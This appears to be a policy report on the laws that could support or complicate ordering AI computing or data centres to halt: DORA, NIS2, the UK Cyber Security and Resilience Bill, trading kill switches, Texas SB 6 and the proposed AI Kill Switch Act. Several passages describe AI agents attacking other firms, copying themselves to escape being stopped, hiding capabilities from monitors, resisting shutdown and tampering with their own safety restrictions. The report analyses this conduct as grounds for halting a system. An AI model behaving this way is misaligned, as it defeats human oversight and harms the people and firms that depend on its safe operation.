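The British list has four companies, compared with nineteen on the EU's first list. All four belong to cloud and technology groups, and none is mainly a developer of AI models. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury has said it may add more companies over time.

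The PRA's *Critical Third Parties* sets out the suppliers' duties, which match those in the FCA's and the Bank's own rules. Most apply only to systemic services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. For each one, the supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption, test whether it could stay within that level, and tell its financial customers what the level is. If a cloud company told the Leeds bank that its maximum was 24 hours, the bank would know that it needed another way to meet its own 12-hour limit.

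Suppliers must also, within twelve months of designation, map what each systemic service depends on and write a playbook for handling incidents. The first four suppliers designated have until July 2027 to do this. Their first self-assessments were due by October 2026.

An order to shut down a cloud region would almost certainly count as an incident under these rules, since the definition covers any event that seriously disrupts a systemic service. The supplier would have to report it to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable, giving the expected recovery time and, if known, the cause. It must also notify the regulators immediately of anything that could seriously affect its ability to deliver, including sanctions or investigations by an authority in another country. The regulators might therefore learn that an order was coming, but this second rule does not require the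 supplier to tell the banks.

The supplier must also prepare for the termination of a systemic service "for any reason", including by arranging to end it in an orderly way and return its customers' data. A halt order that takes effect at once leaves no time to do this. The bank would still need its data to restart elsewhere, and a supplier that had stored it only in the closed region might be unable to return it.

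The regulators' powers depend on the service supplied, so they cover a British bank's supplier even if its computers are abroad. Unlike the EU, the UK does not require a foreign supplier to set up a local subsidiary. Like the firms they serve, suppliers can claim relief from the rules in an emergency.

### Directing a supplier to stop or continue

The Bank of England explains that the law lets British regulators direct a critical third party in writing to do, or not to do, anything they specify. They can also take enforcement action against it. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer can go no further than making recommendations.

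In principle, this power could work as a limited halt order. SS6/24 gives the example of many firms relying on one AI model from a critical third party. If the model gradually stopped working as intended, the firms might all make the same bad trades. The regulators could direct the supplier to withdraw the model from financial firms, but this would cause an outage at all of them at once. They could not use the power to stop the supplier from offering the model to a hospital or a retailer, because it covers only services to the financial sector.

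The regime exists to protect financial stability, so the regulators seem more likely to direct a supplier to restore a service than to stop one. The shutdown power that British MPs proposed in 2026 would be separate from theirs, so the regulators could direct a cloud company to restore a region that another authority had ordered it to close.

### The May 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on cyber resilience and frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). According to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the statement indicated how the FCA expects firms to apply existing requirements, without adding new ones.

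In the statement, the FCA and the other two authorities warned that the models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. CMS's *Joint statement on Frontier AI models and cyber resilience* (2026) lists the areas where the authorities wanted firms to act: governance and strategy, finding and managing vulnerabilities, third-party risks, protection, and response and recovery.

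The warning affects which scenarios a bank should regard as plausible. The PRA had accepted that rapid technological change might leave a firm unable to stay within its tolerance for a while, because improvements take time. A bank that suffers an AI-driven attack can still argue this, but less convincingly now that the authorities have told firms to prepare.

The authorities also wanted firms to be able to contain threats, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Containing an attack can mean taking a bank's systems offline. If the Leeds bank isolated its payment system to stop an intruder and could not yet trust its records, the FCA's guidance would support keeping payments offline past the twelve-hour limit.

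## Which other laws require critical infrastructure to stay available?

Cybersecurity laws for critical infrastructure put continuity duties directly on the companies that run data centres. DORA and the British financial rules mainly bind firms that use computing. An authority that wanted to close a data centre would send its order to the operator, which may have no financial licence. The EU's cybersecurity duties have been in force since November 2024. Britain's were close to enactment at the end of November 2026, and Singapore's parliament had passed a similar law in October.

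### The EU's rules for cloud companies and data centres

The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU's general cybersecurity law for critical sectors. It covers about 160,000 organisations, including manufacturers, food companies and postal services, according to Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026). Each member state must write the directive into its own law, but the detailed duties for eleven kinds of digital company are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which applies directly across the EU.

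The eleven kinds include cloud companies, data-centre operators and managed service providers (which run other organisations' IT systems). AI developers are not on the list, though one that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud company.

The company behind the Dublin region therefore has its own continuity duties, whatever it has promised the payment company. It must assess its risks, look for single points of failure and estimate how a severe disruption would affect its business. It then writes a continuity and disaster recovery plan, which should normally set out the order in which it will restore its operations and a recovery objective for each. The company chooses these objectives itself, and the regulation sets no limit like the two-hour one for clearing houses.

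The regulation also requires "at least partial redundancy" of systems, facilities, equipment, qualified staff and communication channels. A data centre that needs three cooling units on a hot day has partial redundancy if it has four, because it can lose one and carry on. Full redundancy would take six. How much is enough depends on the operator's own risk assessment. Some of the regulation's requirements apply only "where appropriate", and an operator that skips one must record its reasons. The redundancy requirement is not qualified in this way, but an operator too small to meet it may take other measures that serve the same purpose.

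The only rule on distance is that backup copies must be outside the main system's network and far enough away "to escape any damage from a disaster at the main site". The Dublin operator could store its copies in Cork. It would not need a second region ready to take over, and a spare building on the same campus might count as its redundant facility.

The copies must include configuration data, meaning the settings needed to rebuild a system. Because EU law requires these copies, an operator ordered to close its Dublin site would still have what it needed to rebuild its systems elsewhere. To prevent this, an authority would have to extend its order to the copies. It is less clear whether the duty covers everything customers store, so the payment company would be unwise to rely on it for its own data.

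EU law requires operators, where appropriate, to protect their sites from power failures and sign contracts for emergency supplies, such as generator fuel. They must also consider duplicating their utility services. These rules encourage operators to have backup power, which Colgan and colleagues warned can defeat an attempt to cut off a data centre. An authority would do better to order the operator to shut down than to cut the site's electricity, because the operator can also switch off the generators.

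### Does an ordered shutdown count as an incident?

The continuity plan applies "in the case of incidents", and operators must report significant ones. The definition of an incident in Springlex's *Article 8 Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers* (2024) covers any event that compromises the availability of data or services, whatever its cause, so closing a data centre under an order is probably an incident.

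A halt to computing would easily be a significant incident. For a data centre, a complete loss of service counts however short it is, and limited availability counts after an hour. A cloud company has to report when a service is completely down for more than 30 minutes. It must also report when availability is limited for more than an hour and this affects more than 5 per cent of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

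An order to stop a single customer's workload is harder to classify. If the authority told the cloud company to shut down one customer's AI agents and leave everything else running, almost no users would notice. But an incident is also significant if it could cost the operator more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower, and the Commission counts lost revenue. If the customer pays €25,000 a day, a large cloud company's loss would pass €500,000 on the twenty-first day. Because the test includes losses an incident could cause, a company that expected a long halt might have to report it at the start. The company could argue that its service was working normally and that it had only stopped serving one customer.

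Under NIS2, an operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month, according to Shelby. The national cybersecurity authority would therefore hear of a sudden shutdown within a day even if another body ordered it. Scheduled interruptions are exempt. The Commission seems to have had maintenance and contractual arrangements in mind, but an operator with two weeks' notice of a closure could argue that it was scheduled.

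The duty to recover is easier to reconcile with a halt order. Operators must restore operations according to their own plans. As under DORA, a plan can list a halt order among the conditions that deactivate it. The law sets no recovery deadline, so an operator that stayed shut for three weeks would not breach one.

Few operators are likely to have planned for a halt order. The Commission's examples of threats include sabotage, civil unrest and toxic waste, but not a lawful order from a public authority. Its scenarios for banks also omit such orders.

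### Britain's plan to regulate data centres

Britain had never set minimum legal standards for the resilience of data centres, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set them by amending regulations from 2018, which already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The Bill would make running a large data centre an essential service.

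The thresholds depend on a site's rated IT load, the power its computing equipment normally draws. The Bill covers data centres that serve other organisations from 1 megawatt and those that serve only their owner from 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It would not cover a 3-megawatt data centre that the Leeds bank owned for its own use, but if the bank rented space in one that size, the Bill would bind the company that ran it. The government reasons that losing a small private site affects fewer people, although the bank's own site would carry its 600,000 daily payments. The bank's financial regulators would still expect it to protect those payments.

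Foreign operators are covered if they provide the service in the UK. Ordinary server rooms are not covered, and some national security and intelligence sites are exempt.

Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems, which Gowling WLG takes to include redundancy and recovery planning. The Bill sets no detailed standards, such as a recovery time or a distance between sites. A statutory code of practice is to explain what is appropriate. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the department that was going to write the code no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill.

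Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the duties. The government first wanted Ofcom to share this role with a department, but MPs in committee made it the sole regulator. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), a record of the committee's debate on 5 February, operators would have to give Ofcom their addresses, contact details and directors' names within three months of coming under the regime, and report any change within seven days. Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman, pointed out that operators of other essential services have no such duty. He said the government knows little about the data-centre sector.

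The register would also help authorities deliver a halt order by identifying the operators. But it would list companies and their services, not the AI systems running in their buildings, so it would not have helped anyone trace the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The Lords added a clause that deals with part of this gap. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, Miller explains that the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller objects that a company which never monitored its agents has no oversight to lose, and that reporting near misses would be voluntary.

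### When customers would find out

Under the Bill, an operator would have 24 hours from becoming aware of an incident to send a first notification and 72 hours to send a full report. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the operator would not have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, or give them the details, until after the full report.

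If an authority closed a British data centre at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the operator would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send its first notification and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send the full one. A customer with a monitoring program like the Dublin company's would switch to a spare site within a minute or two of the closure. It could then run the halted workload there for three days before the Bill required the operator to explain why the first site had closed.

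Contracts can require faster notice, and British financial regulators already require critical suppliers to tell affected firms as soon as practicable. The financial rule would not protect a hospital or a water company, so it would depend on its contract.

Some cloud companies might have to report the same shutdown twice, because the Information Commission already regulates cloud services and the Bill would make Ofcom the regulator of the data centres in which they run. Mondaq reports that Microsoft asked the government to exclude data centres that a company operates solely to deliver another regulated service.

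The maximum fine for a serious breach would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Shelby. Ignoring a regulator's direction could cost another £100,000 a day.

### Suppliers to essential services

The Bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, which would bring some AI developers under the law. According to Shelby, the supplier must provide goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service and rely on network and information systems to do so, and an incident affecting those systems must be able to seriously disrupt the essential service.

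A developer whose model a water company uses to control its pumps could meet all three. The developer would then have its own security duties, and a regulator would supervise it. The developer of the Leeds bank's fraud model probably could not be designated on the basis of its work for the bank, because banking is not one of the sectors in the 2018 regulations. The Treasury would have to use its separate power to designate critical suppliers to the financial sector.

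### Where the Bill stood in December 2026

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. It passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and entered the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers considered it in committee on 1 and 3 September, where proposals included an AI "kill switch" that the government resisted. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

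The duties will not take effect immediately on Royal Assent. Ministers must first make secondary legislation, which will also set how serious an incident must be before operators have to report it. The government intends to give operators time to prepare.

### Licences in Singapore

On 7 October 2026, Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires large data centres to hold a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Data centres need a licence if they average at least S$100 million a year in revenue from Singapore users or require at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity. About two thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet at least one of these thresholds. Licensed data centres will have to account for risks such as fire, flood, power cuts and faulty system settings. The regulator, IMDA,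 can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who spoke for the Bill, argued that many digital services often depend on the same data centre, so a disruption there affects all of them. His argument also applies to an order that closes the data centre. The licensing authority will know better than most which services such an order would interrupt, so it would be sensible to consult it first.

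### The user's duty and the operator's duty

An operator that receives a halt order and also has a continuity duty is in a fairly good position to deal with both, because it can turn off its own automatic recovery and explain the outage to its regulator. In the EU, its crisis procedures must already include a way to communicate with the authorities.

The cloud company needs to know exactly what the order covers. If the order names only one building in Dublin, the company's software may restart the dangerous workload in another building nearby. If the order also names the workload, the company can exclude it from the restart.

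A customer of the closed building may have a stricter duty to recover than the building's operator, and much less information. This causes harm only if the customer's service depends on the halted workload. A hospital that kept patient records in the building should restore them elsewhere as fast as it can, and such recovery duties make closing a whole site less dangerous.

The owner of the halted workload may have no legal duty to keep it running. An AI developer testing agents for its own research, for example, is not providing an essential service, so none of these laws would require it to restart the agents at another site.

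The American agencies' 2003 paper belongs with the laws for data center users, since it addressed clearing and settlement firms, not the companies that ran data centers for them. It recommended more distance between primary and backup sites than most of the newer rules do, but as a goal rather than a requirement.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they ask for | Protection against a local disaster | Would these firms receive an order to close a data centre? |
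|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interagency paper (2003) | Clearing and settlement firms | Recovery within two hours, or four for other significant firms, as goals | Distant back-up sites on separate utilities, with no minimum distance | Only if they run their own |
| DORA | Financial firms | Adequate redundancy, yearly tests, exit plans | Distant second site for securities depositories and clearing houses only | Only if they run their own |
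| NIS2 implementing regulation | Cloud companies, data-centre operators and nine other kinds of digital company | Continuity plan, backups, at least partial redundancy | Backup copies beyond the reach of a disaster at the main site | Yes, if they run it |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law in November 2026) | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if only for the owner's use | Appropriate and proportionate measures | No distance set | Yes |
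| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill (passed October 2026) | Data centres with S$100 million in local revenue or 10 MW | A licence, with resilience and energy-efficiency requirements | Preparation for fire, flood and power cuts | Yes |

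## Where do the same rules require the ability to disconnect or switch off?

Many rules that require firms to keep services running also require them to be able to cut connections, withdraw trading orders or stop using a supplier. Legislators treated disconnection as part of resilience because a fault or an attack can spread from one firm to the next. Texas similarly requires utilities to be able to cut power to large new data centres during an electricity shortage. Most of these measures, though, isolate one system from another and leave the computers on both sides running.

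### Cutting a connection under DORA

Article 9 of the European Union's DORA requires financial firms to design their network connections so that the firms can sever or segment them instantly. Segmenting means dividing a network so that traffic no longer passes between its parts. The aim is to prevent contagion, "especially for interconnected financial processes". Small firms under DORA's simplified rules do not have this duty.

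Suppose the Dublin payment company has direct links to 40 banks, and one bank reports that an intruder has reached the computers that approve its card payments. The company cuts that bank's link. The bank's customers can no longer pay by card, but customers of the other 39 can, and the company's own systems keep working. If the intruder is instead inside one of the company's own systems, the company can disconnect that system and keep the rest connected.

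Article 9 requires the ability to cut a connection but leaves the firm to decide when to use it. Article 11 gives some direction by requiring firms to activate containment plans "without delay", with measures suited to each type of incident. It also requires them to limit damage and prioritise resuming their activities, but does not rank the two. An engineer who suspects an intrusion therefore has to decide whether its possible spread is worse than the certain outage caused by disconnecting. Firms may automate the isolation of affected systems during a cyber-attack, but DORA does not require it.

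The European Commission's technical rules under DORA add measures for temporarily isolating parts of a network and individual devices. They also require a separate network for administering systems, which engineers could use to reach a machine after cutting its ordinary connections. Firms must be able to identify each person and system that uses their data, and must withdraw access once it is no longer necessary. A company that had given an AI agent its own account could therefore cut off the agent's access by closing that account, without isolating any part of the network.

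Cutting a connection can trigger the company's failover. If engineers isolate the Dublin system to contain an intruder, the monitoring program moves payments to Frankfurt about half a minute later, and the records copied there may already include the intruder's changes. Since Article 12 forbids firms from activating backups in a way that endangers security, the company needs a way to keep the Frankfurt system from taking over while it checks the records. It could use the same control to obey a halt order.

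### Making a firm stop using a supplier

Under Article 42 of DORA, a national supervisor can order a financial firm to stop using a critical supplier's service, partly or completely, until the supplier has dealt with the risks that the Lead Overseer identified. The supervisor can also make the firm end the contract if necessary, or if the supplier refuses an inspection.

The process takes months. The Lead Overseer has up to three months after an investigation to issue its recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to respond. National supervisors then inform the supplier's customers of the risks. If a supervisor thinks a customer is not addressing those risks, it warns the customer that it may order a suspension within 60 days unless the customer's contracts address them. Even then, it must give the customer enough time to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

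The supervisor must weigh how serious the supplier's failings are, how long they have lasted, whether they were deliberate or negligent, and whether they made a financial crime possible. It must also consider whether the suspension would put the customer's own business at risk despite the customer's efforts to avoid disruption. Article 42 is unusual in requiring the authority that orders a disconnection to consider the outage it will cause. The supervisor can still act despite that risk, and a firm that had never looked for an alternative supplier would have a weak claim to leniency.

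Failover would not help the Dublin company during a suspension if both of its copies ran on the same supplier's service. The supplier would keep operating, and a bank in another member state could continue using it unless the bank's own supervisor also acted.

This power could affect AI indirectly. The 2025 list of critical suppliers includes the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft. Since a supervisor may suspend part of a service, it could probably forbid banks to use the AI models a cloud company hosts but let them keep using its storage. Shops and hospitals could still use the models.

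### Withdrawing orders from an exchange

In algorithmic trading, software decides what to buy or sell and sends orders to exchanges with little or no human involvement, so a faulty program can place thousands of bad orders before anyone notices. For years, EU rules have therefore required investment firms that trade this way to have an off switch, called a "kill functionality". The requirement is in Article 12 of a European Commission regulation, in a chapter headed *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

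The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, meaning those not yet matched with a buyer or seller, on any exchange it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Suppose a firm has 9,000 orders waiting on four exchanges, and one of its algorithms has misread a price and placed 2,500 of them. Tracing lets the firm cancel those 2,500 and keep the other 6,500, instead of having to cancel all 9,000 or leave the bad orders in place.

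ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine switches with written procedures instead of connecting a single button to every system, as long as one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. For firms that do have a button, ESMA recommended gradual steps, because withdrawing everything at once can disrupt a market.

Brokers and exchanges can also stop a firm's orders if the firm does not. Some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's trading code, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires those brokers to be able to block or cancel such orders automatically. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function. An exchange can use it at the request of a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book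 contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange's operator or a public authority has suspended trading.

The exchange stays open throughout, and completed trades stand unless the exchange has separate grounds to cancel them. The kill function does not necessarily stop the algorithm either, because Article 12 covers orders. If the firm cancelled 2,500 orders but left the faulty program connected, the program could send more within moments. The firm also has to shut the program down or block its access.

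### Holding back a system that could restart

Clearing houses and settlement systems are under the most pressure to restart quickly, but international regulators have told them not to sacrifice safety to do so. The advice comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) at the Bank for International Settlements and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. Their *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) asks these systems to be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme but plausible scenarios.

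CPMI and IOSCO say that an operator able to resume within the two-hour target should still "exercise judgment" so that restarting does not increase the risks to itself or to connected firms, while bearing in mind that settling by the end of the day is crucial. Like the British regulators in their exception for impact tolerances, they separate the ability to restore a service from the decision to restore it.

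Suppose malicious software alters a clearing house's records at 11 a.m. Its spare system could be running by 1 p.m., but its engineers do not yet know whether the spare holds the same false records. They keep it off until 4 p.m., correct the data and finish settlement at 6 p.m. This would be consistent with the guidance. Failing to finish that day would be much more serious, and the guidance recommends planning for this too, for example by processing critical transactions by hand. The guidance allows for judgement about a delay of hours, so it would give a clearing house little help during a three-week halt.

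In 2016, industry sources objected that resuming quickly after an extreme attack would be difficult and even dangerous, according to Central Banking's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*. The qualification addresses part of this objection, since operators do not have to restart a system they believe is unsafe, but it does not make the two-hour capability any easier to build.

Ten years later the same bodies took the danger more seriously. CPMI-IOSCO's voluntary *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) warns that an operator that resumes within two hours of an attack may return to the vulnerable state that let the attacker in. It adds that AI-driven attackers can now find a weakness and write a tool to exploit it within hours, whereas defenders' procedures often assumed days or weeks. It suggests automated controls that stop compromised services, and it lists conditions for a safe restart,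 including that the operator has removed the root cause, checked the restored data and confirmed that the problem has not spread to connected firms.

The toolkit also covers disconnecting other firms. A clearing house may cut off one member, several members or itself. A member may also cut itself off, but would probably need the clearing house's approval to return. CPMI and IOSCO recommend writing the criteria into the rulebook beforehand, partly to reduce the risk of litigation. To reconnect, a member works out what went wrong, repairs its systems and provides evidence that they are sound. The connection is then tested before business resumes.

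A member that is cut off from a clearing house still owes its debts. If a bank owes €30 million that afternoon and can't pay because its network link is down, the missed payment could look like a default even though the bank has the money. The toolkit therefore recommends agreeing on another way to tell the bank what it owes and to receive the payment. An authority that halted a bank's computers would create the same problem.

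The toolkit also describes a "non-similar facility", a backup that performs an operator's core functions using different technology from the main site. It is meant to keep working if an attack exploits a flaw in the main site's software, but it would also keep working if the operator were ordered to stop using that software. If a clearing house's main site depended on a particular AI model and its backup did not, the clearing house could obey an order to stop using the model and keep clearing. CPMI and IOSCO warn that such a facility is expensive and complex, and may introduce new vulnerabilities.

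In 2022 the two bodies reviewed how these systems had applied the international standards. They found one serious concern, about the consistency of operators' response and recovery plans, and four lesser ones about planning and testing. A clearing house may therefore have the right to hold back but not be well prepared to use it.

EU clearing houses also have less room for judgement, because their two-hour limit and end-of-day deadline are binding. One that deliberately stayed offline longer could cite DORA's rule against activating backups when doing so would endanger security.

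### Disconnecting a data centre from the grid

In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texas households without power while large industrial users nearby kept running, an executive at the power company NRG told Utility Dive. Texas has since changed its rules for large new users through a law known as SB 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). ERCOT runs most of the state's grid.

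The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives utilities two ways to reduce a data centre's demand in an emergency. The stricter one applies to customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the customer's supply during "firm load shed", the deliberate blackouts that a grid operator orders when demand exceeds supply. The utility should consult the customer where feasible. Certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt, but data centres as a class are not. Utility Dive reports a 75-megawatt threshold for the rule, but this part of the Act sets no minimum size.

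The other power applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts that have backup generators able to meet at least half their demand. The state's utility commission may lower the 75-megawatt threshold. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order these sites to run their generators or use less power. The customer chooses which, so a data centre can comply without switching off any computers. But the Act does not excuse breaches of emissions limits, so a site whose permit restricts its generators might have to reduce its computing instead.

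A 200-megawatt data centre with 120 megawatts of generators would have to shut down 80 megawatts of equipment, or 40 per cent of the site, if the utility cut off all its grid supply during a deliberate blackout. The Act does not govern which equipment is shut down. The operator might pause the training of an AI model, which can usually resume from a saved copy, and keep its cloud customers running, or do the opposite if the training run were worth more.

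Under a separate voluntary scheme, ERCOT is to pay users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their demand in an expected emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice and must then keep their demand down until the emergency ends or the grid can safely supply it again. A day's notice would be enough for many data centres to move urgent work to another state.

### What these switches would do to a dangerous AI workload

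| Rule | Who decides | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 9 | The financial firm | Traffic over a network link | The computers at both ends |
| DORA, Article 42 | A national supervisor | A financial firm's use of a critical supplier's service | The supplier and its other customers |
| Trading kill functions | The trading firm, its broker or the exchange, sometimes after an authority's suspension | Unmatched orders | The exchange and the algorithm |
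| CPMI-IOSCO guidance | The operator of the clearing or settlement system | The restart of an unsafe system | Manual settlement and unaffected parts |
| Texas SB 6 | The grid operator or utility | Grid electricity | Whatever the site's generators can support |

If an AI agent that the Dublin company uses for fraud checks started breaking into other firms' computers, severing its connections would be the best response on this list, because an agent with no connections can do little harm even if it is still computing. The company can cut them within seconds without waiting for an authority.

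Disconnecting an agent works only if the company controls all the connections. If the agent runs on its developer's computers, the company can cut its own link, but the developer's other customers remain exposed. A capable agent might also have copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed.

Isolation is less useful when the danger lies in what the computers are producing. A developer could use machines with no outside connection to train a model capable of designing weapons. Cutting the network would not interrupt the training or remove the finished model, which anyone with access to the machines could copy.

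Most of these rules would not bind that developer. DORA, the trading rules and the CPMI-IOSCO guidance cover financial firms and the systems that serve them. Only the Texas law would reach a data centre built solely for AI, and it allows disconnection only to protect the grid. The disconnection equipment would remain in place at other times, but the Act does not authorise anyone to use it on the basis of what the computers are doing, and the generators could keep them running if someone did.

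The trading rules are the best model for a halt power, even though they cover stopping only orders, not computing. They require a firm to know which program is responsible for each action, to be able to stop all of them or just one with a single decision, and to have someone else who can act if the firm doesn't. Nobody could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face this way until OpenAI traced them. To stop the computing itself, an authority would need a power written for AI systems or data centres.

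## Who can order computing to halt, and what do those powers say about essential services?

Few laws written for AI let a government order a system to stop. The two most detailed proposals, one in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, had not become law at the start of December 2026. For now, authorities in both countries have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as export control.

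Both proposals list trouble in critical infrastructure as one reason to order a halt, but neither requires the authority to consider first which services the halt would interrupt.

### What existing law allows

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty fully specifies how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

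Article 14 of the EU AI Act, one of the better-known provisions, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of what people use them for. Once the rules for these systems apply, it must be possible to interrupt one "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This design requirement ensures that someone can stop the system, but it doesn't give a regulator the power to order a stop, so it needs no rules on notice or appeal.

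The words "safe state" give essential services a little protection. If a water company uses an AI system to run the pumps that fill a reservoir, cutting the system off while the pumps are running could cause a flood, so a safe state might mean switching them to a timer. But Perez points out that requirements like this one rarely settle what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A system that shut down every pump in an orderly way might comply even if the town then ran out of water.

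Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez cites it and Article 14 as examples of lawmakers treating a stop as a technical feature, when the harder task is to decide who may use it and on what evidence.

The US Congress has not enacted a law on stopping AI systems. State laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to halt a running system. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14,409, which covers the risks of advanced models and agents. It does not specify who may order a halt, and it expressly excludes a licensing requirement for developing new models.

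The government has found other ways to stop AI companies. Its June directive to Anthropic was an export-control measure, and it has published neither the directive nor its legal basis. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to delay the release of its GPT-5.6 model, relying on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

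Regulators can also stop an AI system that forms part of something they already license. Perez studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI and found that a government order had stopped the system in 58. For example, American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because its flight-control software had played a part in two fatal crashes. In 2021 California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. American AI developers hold no comparable licence for their models, so regulators have none to suspend.

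Courts stopped the system in another 41 incidents. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. American courts have also issued emergency orders against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Such orders can reach the underlying infrastructure, but investigators have to find the machines and then persuade a judge. The harm may continue in the meantime.

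### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Under the text that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and could order the companies to stop them after a serious incident.

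The law would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update the definitions every year, so it could widen or narrow the law without another vote in Congress. A specialised fraud model would probably cost far less than $100 million to develop, so the law would affect the Leeds bank only if its fraud check ran on a large general-purpose model.

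The order would go to the company that offers the model, not to a data-centre owner that only rents out machines. The bill therefore avoids the least selective kind of halt order, which closes a whole site. But an order to the developer would not stop other companies from running their copies of a published model.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes these rules, it must consider a graduated scheme for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. The company might then slow the model down, reduce its computing power, switch off one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down.

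The scheme could also include moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This would suit the Leeds bank, whose staff could keep up with the payments that an older model held back.

The department must also consider the risk that these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it has to consider this risk and the graduated scheme only when it writes the rules. An emergency order must instead be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A complete shutdown might meet that test in a grave incident and still disable software that a hospital relies on. The department could order a gentler measure or a move to a backup, but it would not have to.

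### What would trigger an American order, and how to challenge it

The department could issue an order once it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage
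- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model)

Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is broader than that, because most of the incidents it covers need not have hurt anyone. A coding assistant that switched off a safety restriction to finish its task might qualify, although the department could order only a proportionate response.

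In another way the power is narrow, because the department must find that an incident "has occurred". Evidence that a model was likely to cause a disaster next week would not be enough unless the model had already misbehaved in one of these ways.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm to the department that it had carried out the order, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. The notice would have to explain how the order might affect them. This is more than most continuity laws would give a bank in the same position, but because the notice comes after the order, a customer would have no time to prepare.

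A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to keep obeying the order while it waited. The department would have five days to respond, and if it did not, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days.

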